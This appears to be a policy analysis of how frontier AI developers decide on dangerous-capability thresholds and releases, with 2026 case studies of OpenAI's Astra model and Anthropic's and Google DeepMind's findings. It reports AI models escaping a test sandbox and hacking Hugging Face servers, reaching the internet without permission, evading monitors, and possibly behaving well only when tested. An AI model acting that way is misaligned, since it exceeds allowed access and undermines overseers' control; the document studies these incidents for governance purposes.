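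This is a reasonable reaction to thresholds that turned out to be ambiguous, but it makes the two powers harder to separate. A single report now combines a scientific judgment about the model with a judgment about whether the safeguards are sufficient, so someone who wants a release can offset bad findings about the model with optimism about the safeguards. A company could avoid this by having one team write and sign the capabilities section before another team writes the rest.

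Version 3.0 gives outsiders a larger role. For its most capable models, Anthropic commits in some circumstances to having outside experts review the risk report. The reviewers should know the field, have no major conflicts of interest and see a version with few or no redactions. They can publish their criticism, as METR did in 2026, but cannot block a release. The board and the Trust can act on a review, but neither is responsible for making the determination.

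### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind spreads the decision across several internal bodies. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. Staff run early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels, and the company then prepares a response plan. If criminals or terrorists could misuse a model's abilities, the company releases it only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

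Earlier in 2025, Google DeepMind had listed three bodies that might approve a response plan: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. The list used "and/or", so an outsider could not tell which of them would decide about a particular model. The framework also did not explain how the councils chose their members or what happened when they disagreed.

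Councils have some advantages over a single executive. Several people have to be persuaded, and some may come from parts of Google that gain little from the launch. But when several councils share responsibility, each can assume that another has examined the tests. The management of Google DeepMind's parent company can also overrule any of the councils. The published rules give no outside body the right to stop a release.

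The table compares the rules of the three companies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic until February 2026 | Anthropic since then | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Staff under the head of safety, sometimes with outside testers | Research staff, sometimes with outside testers | Research staff, sometimes with outside testers | Research staff, sometimes with outside testers |
| Who makes the determination | Safety Advisory Group, though leadership has the final say on all decisions | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, mainly through regular risk reports | Management; the rules name no one person |
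| Who chooses the response | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management | One or more internal councils |
| Who can overrule whom | Leadership can overrule the advisory group; the board can overrule leadership; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The board can overrule the executives | The board can overrule the executives | Google's management can overrule the councils |
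| What outsiders can do | Advise if OpenAI asks; embedded assessors can also publish | Give feedback | Review some risk reports and publish criticism | Advise if the company asks |

### Other developers

The rules varied widely among the first frameworks from five other developers. Under Meta's, from February 2025, research and product teams assessed the remaining risk, and a leadership team then approved the model or asked for more tests or safeguards. Amazon's had senior leaders approve the safeguards for a model that had crossed a threshold. Both were simpler versions of the three leading companies' process, with managers making the final choice.

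Microsoft's framework had staff send a recommendation to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates. These executives are at least one step removed from the team that builds the model. Microsoft also wrote that the framework was subject to internal audit and board oversight, which few AI developers mentioned. xAI said it intended to name an owner for each major risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control. This makes clear whom to blame, but that person may still be judging their own work.

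G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, came closest to giving the decision to a separate body. It described a Frontier AI Governance Board consisting of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. None of these jobs involves building the models. G42 also planned yearly internal audits. But the board's members are managers, not company directors, so the chief executive can probably still control their careers.

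### A scoring of twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in other dangerous industries and covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The twelve included all eight companies above.

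The governance criteria closely match the framework by Campos and colleagues because SaferAI developed both. They cover risk owners, go/no-go procedures, challenge to managers, audit, board oversight, safety culture and openness. A company could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully its framework described the practice.

Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

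The companies scored especially poorly on the roles that could separate the two powers. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve scored zero. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. A company can score well for describing a committee that rarely meets. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have had internal auditors for years, whether or not their AI frameworks mention them, but those auditors may not examine tests of dangerous capabilities.

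A total score can also obscure who decides. A clear rule that the chief executive makes every decision could earn points for having a procedure, even though it gives one person both powers. The scorers chose their criteria from a model of risk management that they favour. That model is sensible, but nobody has shown that companies with higher scores make better determinations.

Since the scoring, Anthropic has replaced the policy that the scorers read, and OpenAI has added its legal framework. OpenAI's new text mentions a chief compliance officer and a head of preparedness, but neither a chief risk officer nor an internal audit unit. The California Attorney General's agreement also requires OpenAI to have an audit and risk committee made up entirely of independent directors. In September 2026, the campaigners found no public confirmation that the committee existed. Outside assessors now work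 inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. This does more for independent scrutiny than most changes of wording would, but the companies can still end the arrangement.

### What California requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how the company assesses whether a model has reached a threshold, and how it reviews those assessments and the safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively internally.

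The law also requires "internal governance practices" to make sure that the company carries out these processes, but it does not specify what those practices should be. A company can comply without a chief risk officer, internal auditors or a board risk committee, and it can let the chief executive both make the determination and decide on the response.

Some of the law's other provisions may do more to protect the people who make determinations. A company may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, and must pass those reports to its officers and directors at least every three months. A tester whose manager has hidden a bad result can reach the board this way without going through the chief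 executive. But the tester has to be willing to complain, and the report may not reach the board until after a launch.

Companies must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This gives a public body some information about models customers have never seen, but no power to approve them.

The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In an early test of the law, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it when the company released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The group argued that if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law required little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it.

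Because a company must follow what it publishes, a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. A developer that wrote "the risk team makes the determination, and no executive may change it" could face a penalty if an executive changed it. It would be much harder to prove a violation if the developer had written only that it reaches a "holistic judgment." A legislature could remove this incentive to be vague by requiring every framework to name the person who makes the determination, the person who chooses the response, and anyone who can overrule them.

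## OpenAI's decisions on its Astra model in 2026

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for hacking, the highest level in its rules. From August 2026 the company published dated accounts of what it had found, what it had paused and when it restarted, so outsiders can put most of the decisions in order. It is much harder to tell who made them, because OpenAI usually writes that "we" concluded or paused something, and "we" could mean the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or a research manager.

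| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who decided, according to published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Let a hacking test continue after a security alert | On-call staff advised it |
| July 7 | Resume hacking tests after repairs | Nobody named |
| August 6 | Find that Astra might be Critical | Nobody named; the rules give this task to the Safety Advisory Group |
| August 28 | Restart the largest training run | Nobody named |
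| September 1 | Confirm the Critical rating and plan a limited release | Nobody named |
| September 20 | Pause training and testing of the strongest models | Nobody named |
| September 28 | Hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody named; the head of safety systems explained it |

### A disputed release in February

OpenAI had already had to defend its reading of its own rules that February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in hacking capability. The Preparedness Framework requires such a model to have safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against people's intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, argued that these safeguards were missing.

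OpenAI denied breaking the law. According to Fortune, it said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It said its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

Both sides can cite the framework. In it, OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy when describing the danger from a High model, but does not make it a condition for requiring the safeguard. Nobody is assigned to interpret unclear safeguard rules, so OpenAI decided what this one meant when it had a finished model to release. The autonomy tests were also only proxies, so they left uncertainty about the model's real ability. Under the rule-out standard, that uncertainty would have counted in favour of the extra safeguards.

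### Who could stop a test

That summer OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including a research model it never intended to release. Some of them broke out of their closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Astra was not involved, but the incident led OpenAI to pause some of Astra's training.

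On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff on call traced the activity to one of the hacking tests. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that these staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". The word "advised" suggests that someone else could have decided otherwise, but OpenAI does not name that person.

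The advice may have looked reasonable, since a hacking test is bound to produce some odd activity. But in late May, another team had noticed models communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders who handled another alarm on July 5 did not know about these communications or understand why they mattered.

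The security team then closed the weaknesses it had found, and the tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart. The models reached the internet again on July 8, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until July 19.

An outside investigation does not explain the June decision. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Courts or prosecutors may learn more, since Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

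Stopping one test on June 27 might not have prevented the break-in, because the models later found a different way out of a repaired system. OpenAI concedes that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". The on-call staff seem to have lacked information that colleagues already had. A conflict of interest does not explain the decision well, since no launch depended on the research model and the staff had no obvious stake in it. Giving the decision to more independent people would not have fixed the lack of information unless someone had also told them what the other team saw in May.

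Under the 30-minute rule OpenAI announced in August, staff no longer need to be sure that a serious alarm is real before pausing work. Under this rule, doubt about what the June alert meant would have led to a pause if the alert had counted as serious enough.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this, but both accounts could be largely accurate, because a company can break up a team and keep its people and their tasks. The testing evidently continued, since OpenAI had results and expert assessments of Astra about a week later. The reorganisation matters more for who could object to a release. The head of a separate team can take a disagreement to the company's leadership. If the people who test models and the people who build safeguards all report to Saachi Jain, the head of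 safety, Jain can settle a disagreement between them before anyone else hears of it.

Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's previous head of safety systems had already announced his departure days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The finding of August 6

On the night of August 6, OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It announced the finding the next day. OpenAI accepted restrictions on a valuable model because the evidence was incomplete, though it could have waited for firmer results without obviously breaking a promise.

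The Preparedness Framework includes an urgent procedure for such cases, under which the Safety Advisory Group can speed up its review and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with the company's leadership. OpenAI has not said whether it used this procedure. If it did, the people making the determination and the people choosing the response would have been working together that night. That would be sensible in an emergency, but it would make the two decisions hard to separate afterwards.

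OpenAI quickly set security requirements for internal work with Astra, including isolated test environments, tighter controls on network access and better protection of the model's weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, meaning that the model carried out tasks by itself. A White House official said that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The official did not claim that the government had any part in the decision.

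OpenAI also slowed its training because of what had happened at Hugging Face. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI announced this on August 18, along with the plan to rewrite its framework, and wrote that it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before continuing. It moved safety and alignment work onto the more secure systems first, so that researchers could keep studying the models while much other work waited.

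This slowdown went beyond the company's response to Astra's rating. Executives can always do more than a threshold requires, as they did here. But they can also end a voluntary pause whenever they choose, because no written rule sets the conditions for restarting.

### The written rule to halt

OpenAI's framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level, but OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra in August. On August 18, some training and testing met the new requirements and was going ahead, while a significant number of other jobs were still waiting.

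OpenAI could argue that the rule did not yet apply, because it had found only that Astra might be Critical. The framework calls for extra safeguards during development when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach that level, but does not clearly call for a halt. OpenAI could also argue that it almost immediately met the condition for ending a halt, since it set out new requirements on August 7 and stopped whatever did not meet them.

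Both arguments have problems. Under the rule-out standard, a finding of "cannot rule out" should lead to the same halt as "Critical". OpenAI had still not added a standard for Critical models to its framework, so nobody outside the company can check whether the August 7 requirements amounted to one.

OpenAI and its critics both treat the framework as having some effect. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would slow or stop when it could not sufficiently safeguard a system, "as we have done before" and as the framework requires. Not For Private Gain, which criticises OpenAI for improvising its safeguards, cites the Astra pauses as evidence that the framework was still in force. On the public evidence, OpenAI only partially halted its work, although a strict reading of its rule required it to stop completely.

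The wording makes such a dispute likely. The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, and OpenAI decides when it has done that. An executive who wants to end an expensive halt can therefore declare the list of safeguards complete without denying that the model is dangerous. OpenAI itself must then also judge that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It could instead let the Safety and Security Committee decide when a halt ends.

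### The rating and the release plan of September 1

OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

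Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended web browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. The browser attack let Astra run commands on the computer itself once someone opened a web file.

These results closely match the definition of Critical, but OpenAI still had to use judgment because the definition refers to "many" well-defended systems. OpenAI chose the stricter rating, though a company that wanted to avoid it could have argued that a browser and an operating system were only two.

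In the same announcement, the company judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It planned to make the model available soon, but to limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. Access would then expand through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate security work.

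The evidence on safeguards was encouraging but left room for disagreement. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate monitoring systems to catch the roughly one in twelve attempts that got past Astra's refusals. It also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions. Astra never did, although a model that recognised the test might behave equally well.

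These numbers alone are not enough to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI did not say what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether anyone disagreed or who accepted the risk. It announced the determination, the judgment on safeguards and the release plan together, as a single company position.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, four days before it publicly confirmed that Astra was Critical. It had been holding back such runs, which were for future versions of Astra that would presumably be even more capable. OpenAI wrote that new safety and security requirements were in place before the restart, but it did not say who had checked them.

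Only 25 days passed between the first public warning and the release plan. Executives may have accepted the Critical rating partly because they could still choose a response that let them sell the model. Such a rating can even serve as advertising, since it shows customers how capable the model is. The delay and safeguards were still costly, but OpenAI did not have to choose between rating Astra honestly and releasing it.

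### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, a model in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began to check three minutes later, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

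Monitoring worked much better than in June, but the stop was slow by the company's new standard. Staff may have missed the 30-minute deadline for the most serious alarms, or they may not have classed this alarm as one of them.

OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever program the researcher is running. Any future delay will therefore come almost entirely from people deciding whether to give the order. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company also strengthened its barriers and had its strongest models try to break through them.

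During the pause, OpenAI made its clearest decision against a release. On September 28, a day before its annual developer conference, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that the company's own researchers had raised the security concerns. Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the danger of unauthorised behaviour.

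The concern was the model's behavior, so a capability threshold alone could not justify OpenAI's decision. Researchers' objections reached someone with the power to act on them. Jain, who publicly answered for the result, may have made the decision or only explained it. Outside pressure may also have contributed to the decision, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and several had called for a slower pace.

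### What the board committee did

The best direct evidence that OpenAI's directors use their power is Zico Kolter's testimony that the Safety and Security Committee, which he chairs, had twice formally requested a delay. He testified in court on May 12, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, so his account is stronger evidence than a press statement. But the committee can also require a halt, and he described only requests, which met no pushback. The company may have accepted them because everyone knows the committee can insist, or because the committee asks only for delays that the company can easily bear.

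The testimony came before both Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on July 21 and wrote that the committee was overseeing the company's review and receiving regular briefings on the new security controls. A week later, OpenAI said it would go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures, or whether it had any part in the decisions that led to the incident. The committee's members are part-time directors, and they can't object to a test they haven't heard about. OpenAI didn't mention the committee when it announced the plan to release Astra, though the committee may have examined the plan closely and agreed with it.

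### Reviews between stages

In November, OpenAI described two safety reviews, one before staff use a model and one before release. The reviews cover both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

Staff use deserves its own review because it gives a model far more access. A model at this stage can use the internet and has access to employees' messages, the company's code and its internal systems, according to 日本時事新聞. Before staff use begins, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of real programming work to see how it behaves. Lehane had mentioned a forerunner of this review in September, an alignment test that Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company.

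It is still unclear who judges the model in these reviews. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Because the group's check is optional, the managers who run the process have some influence over which cases it sees.

Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This is one of the few questions the company lets the group decide instead of only making a recommendation.

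### An outside test of the rating

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided the first strong outside check on the rating. On December 1, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was well defended and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to break in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

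The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards, so its result supports OpenAI's determination but has little bearing on whether the company was right to release Astra with the safeguards it chose.

Wrongly finding that a model is below the threshold would be the more dangerous mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure somewhat supports OpenAI's decision to rate that model only High, but the public knows much less about models that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in used previously unknown flaws to enter another company's systems, yet OpenAI describes Astra as the first model it has designated Critical. The research model may not have met the definition, since one break-in does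 not prove that it could attack many well-defended systems. Or OpenAI may not have considered whether the model was Critical until after the damage was done.

The Astra case shows that a company can reach an unwelcome decision even when its chief executive appoints the people who make it and has the final say. But the conditions were favourable, since the test results were overwhelming, a public break-in had just put OpenAI under scrutiny, and the company could still plan a release within a month. A model with borderline results and no safe way to sell it would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

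OpenAI probably already has better evidence on such cases, because under its framework it must document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. If it published those records, with sensitive details removed, for models the group judged to be just below a threshold, outsiders could see how often the group had doubts and what the chief executive did about them.

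## Threshold decisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Since May 2025, Anthropic has given its strongest models the safeguards for its lower biology threshold, at first without proof that any model had crossed it. It has been slower to declare a crossing on novel weapons or automated research, even when it admitted it was unsure. Google DeepMind has reported an early warning, which commits it to less than a full crossing would. Insiders may be leaning towards caution, or they may declare crossings only when the safeguards are ready and the added burden is small. The biology decisions fit both explanations, but the decisions on automated research fit the second somewhat better.

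Most of these decisions appear in system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Anthropic usually writes "we" in them instead of naming who decided. Until February 2026, its policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so they presumably approved the 2025 findings. Management has made these decisions since then.

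| Date | Model | Anthropic's finding | Basis | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | May have crossed the lower biology threshold | Could not rule it out | New safeguards and tighter security |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below the next biology and research thresholds | A difficult judgment | Same level of safeguards |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Probably past the lower biology threshold, below the research one | Expert testing; faster progress credited to human researchers | Safeguards, with exemptions for vetted users |
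| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Below the novel-weapons threshold | Much less clear than for earlier models | Safeguarded version for the public |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as past the lower biology threshold, below the novel-weapons one | Still had earlier models' weaknesses | Same biology safeguards as the public version of Mythos 5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below the novel-weapons threshold | Exercises with expert teams | Safeguarded version for the public, fuller version for vetted organisations |

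### Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic's lower threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explained that its policy's rule-out standard required stronger protections if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

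The evidence was suggestive. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 clearly beat the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on stand-in tasks such as acquiring a virus. Some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model also describes trials of whether it helped people plan to acquire a weapon, and tests of whether it could get around DNA order screening. Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model it tested at the same time, differently because that model improved only modestly and did not come near the threshold.

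Anthropic responded with classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous material. It offered rewards to people who found ways around them and let vetted users apply for exemptions. It also added more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are a large file, so this limit is meant to make them hard to steal unnoticed.

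After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided that its next most advanced model would get the stronger protections even if nobody had determined that it needed them. It wanted to be ready early and to start improving the safeguards. Anthropic had already committed to the protections by the time testers judged Opus 4, so a worrying result could no longer delay the launch much. This removed most of the incentive to understate the risk. The case is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had been months from completion.

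Anthropic kept the right to remove the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also ruled out, as required, that the model had reached the next threshold. For automated research, Anthropic (2025) determined that Opus 4 was below the relevant level, and wrote a trial version of the risk report it would need for a model at or above that level. It had METR and its own Alignment Stress-Testing team review the report, and published both reviews.

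A precautionary finding protects people only if the safeguards then work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, highlighted an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed at the time. When Anthropic disclosed the gap, it raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known weapons. An internal auditor who regularly tested the safeguards might have caught the gap sooner, regardless of who made the original finding.

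### Asking staff whether a model can do their jobs

Anthropic's research threshold concerns whether AI could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up their work. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and counted missing answers as "no".

Staff are a sensible group to ask because they know what the job involves and see the model handle long, untidy projects that no test reproduces. But 16 people are too few to rule out substantial disagreement. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all said the model could not replace a researcher, up to about 17% of the whole staff could still think it could, at 95% confidence.

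The share of staff who say yes is also the wrong measure, because one person who has found a good way to use the model may be right that it can do the work when fifteen colleagues are wrong. Under the rule-out standard, a single informed "yes" should lead to an investigation, and a missing answer should be recorded as missing. Employees also have a stake in the answer. A better survey would be anonymous, ask about particular pieces of work, and come from someone outside the research teams. The company would also decide beforehand how many positive answers would prevent a finding of "not crossed".

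Later decisions depended more on why research was speeding up. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that Anthropic found progress above the previous trend in April 2026. The company attributed this to human research advances rather than to AI, so it concluded that the research threshold had not been met. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. In September, it reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

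METR's study of Anthropic shows how much the threshold decision depends on that attribution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the total pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old pace, just short of the threshold of two. The total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace for AI's part to meet the threshold. METR's estimates of the total ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. These estimates don't establish that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but they are far from ruling it out.

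METR took a similar view of the models Anthropic had in mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). In Anthropic's defence, Brinsa notes that the company's private estimate in August was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. That is a fair reason to believe the threshold had probably not been crossed, but the rule-out standard would have required more certainty.

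In November, Zinner reported Anthropic's disclosure that it had met this threshold because of upcoming models. This is understandable because the models a company uses internally speed up its research, even if they never reach a customer.

Outside testing gave the September finding only limited support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes external results as consistent with its determination on research. METR (2026), whose summary appears in that card, had ten business days of access and five tasks, and said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

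### Known weapons and novel ones

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, the lower one, concerns known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones.

CB-1 soon stopped being controversial. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed it, because the model could save even experts a lot of time, according to *CB Threat Models*, a companion to the notes on that model's card. In September, the company treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities and applied the expanded biology safeguards it already used on Claude Fable 5. Fable, which is for general use, has the same underlying model as Mythos but stronger safeguards. Anthropic did not have to build anything new or delay any launch.

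The CB-2 decision was harder. The threshold originally covered models that could help "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In May 2026 Anthropic reworded it, in what it called a clarification, to require that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon (ConductAtlas, *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*). The next month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but concluded that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

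Those two statements are consistent under the new wording, because a model can help a team of experts a great deal without replacing them. They would have been hard to reconcile under the old wording, unless the model helped only with known weapons. The new wording may be better, but Anthropic adopted it just before a determination that the change made easier to defend. Anthropic could have removed the suspicion that it changed the wording for that reason by publishing its finding under both versions.

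Some of this doubt remained in later findings. On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 placed the model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". In an outside review of the published evidence, MCNAIR noted that this finding rested mostly on exercises with people, in which the model had failed to show strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. Anthropic saw the same failings in Opus 5.5 and concluded that they limited the model's ability to replace scarce experts.

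In November, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to complete research exercises with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. In an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

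Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the labs' safety claims, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. He called the results a modest improvement, although the graders estimated that the labour saved had grown by nearly 80% in seven weeks. He was less happy with the method, because Anthropic had not made clear what result would have counted as a crossing and he was not convinced that such exercises would catch a sudden jump in advance.

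The exercises give some reason for this worry. The teams had significant practical problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the software around the model. If better tools or a clever way of working removed those problems, the same model could become much more useful after the company had cleared it, and a finding based on its earlier failures would no longer hold.

### Google DeepMind's warning levels

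According to ConductAtlas's summary of the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, Google DeepMind reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical capability level, and that its safeguards remained active.

Google DeepMind (2025) says that after an alert, it assesses the model's abilities more fully and then explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels for risks that are significant but not yet critical. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the change, says that reaching one of these levels leads to assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk, and that the company also raised its security standard to cover threats from insiders and well-funded criminals.

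Having several levels makes it easier for a company to admit bad news, because nobody has to choose between "safe" and "stop". It also lets the company report one alert after another without reaching the level that would restrict it most. Outsiders could judge this better if companies stated in each safety report how far the model's results were from the critical level and why they thought the gap was real.

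### Are crossings declared only when they are cheap?

The Opus 4 decision, the best-known example of caution, does little to show which explanation is right. A cautious company would have declared on that evidence that the model might have crossed the threshold, but so would one that cared only about cost, because the classifiers were ready and Anthropic expected them to need only moderate extra computing power. Safeguards remained a fairly small burden afterwards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's safeguards came into play in fewer than 5% of sessions, in which a weaker model answered instead.

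The thresholds that would disrupt Anthropic's business more are more informative. If a model crossed CB-2, Anthropic might have to reconsider giving vetted laboratories a version with looser biology safeguards, as it does with Mythos 5.2. Automated research is a bigger problem because the danger comes from the company's own use of its models, so filtering customers' requests can't reduce it. If Anthropic's decisions depend on how much a crossing would disrupt its business, it should demand more proof before declaring these crossings, and it did. It protected Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, but it judged its July models to be below the research threshold even though it privately thought a twofold speedup plausible.

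When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it expected to treat future models as if they had reached the next autonomy level, and it was preparing safeguards for the next biology level, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Three months later, it replaced the policy that tied safeguards to each level. The levels had proved ambiguous, but they were also about to require more demanding safeguards.

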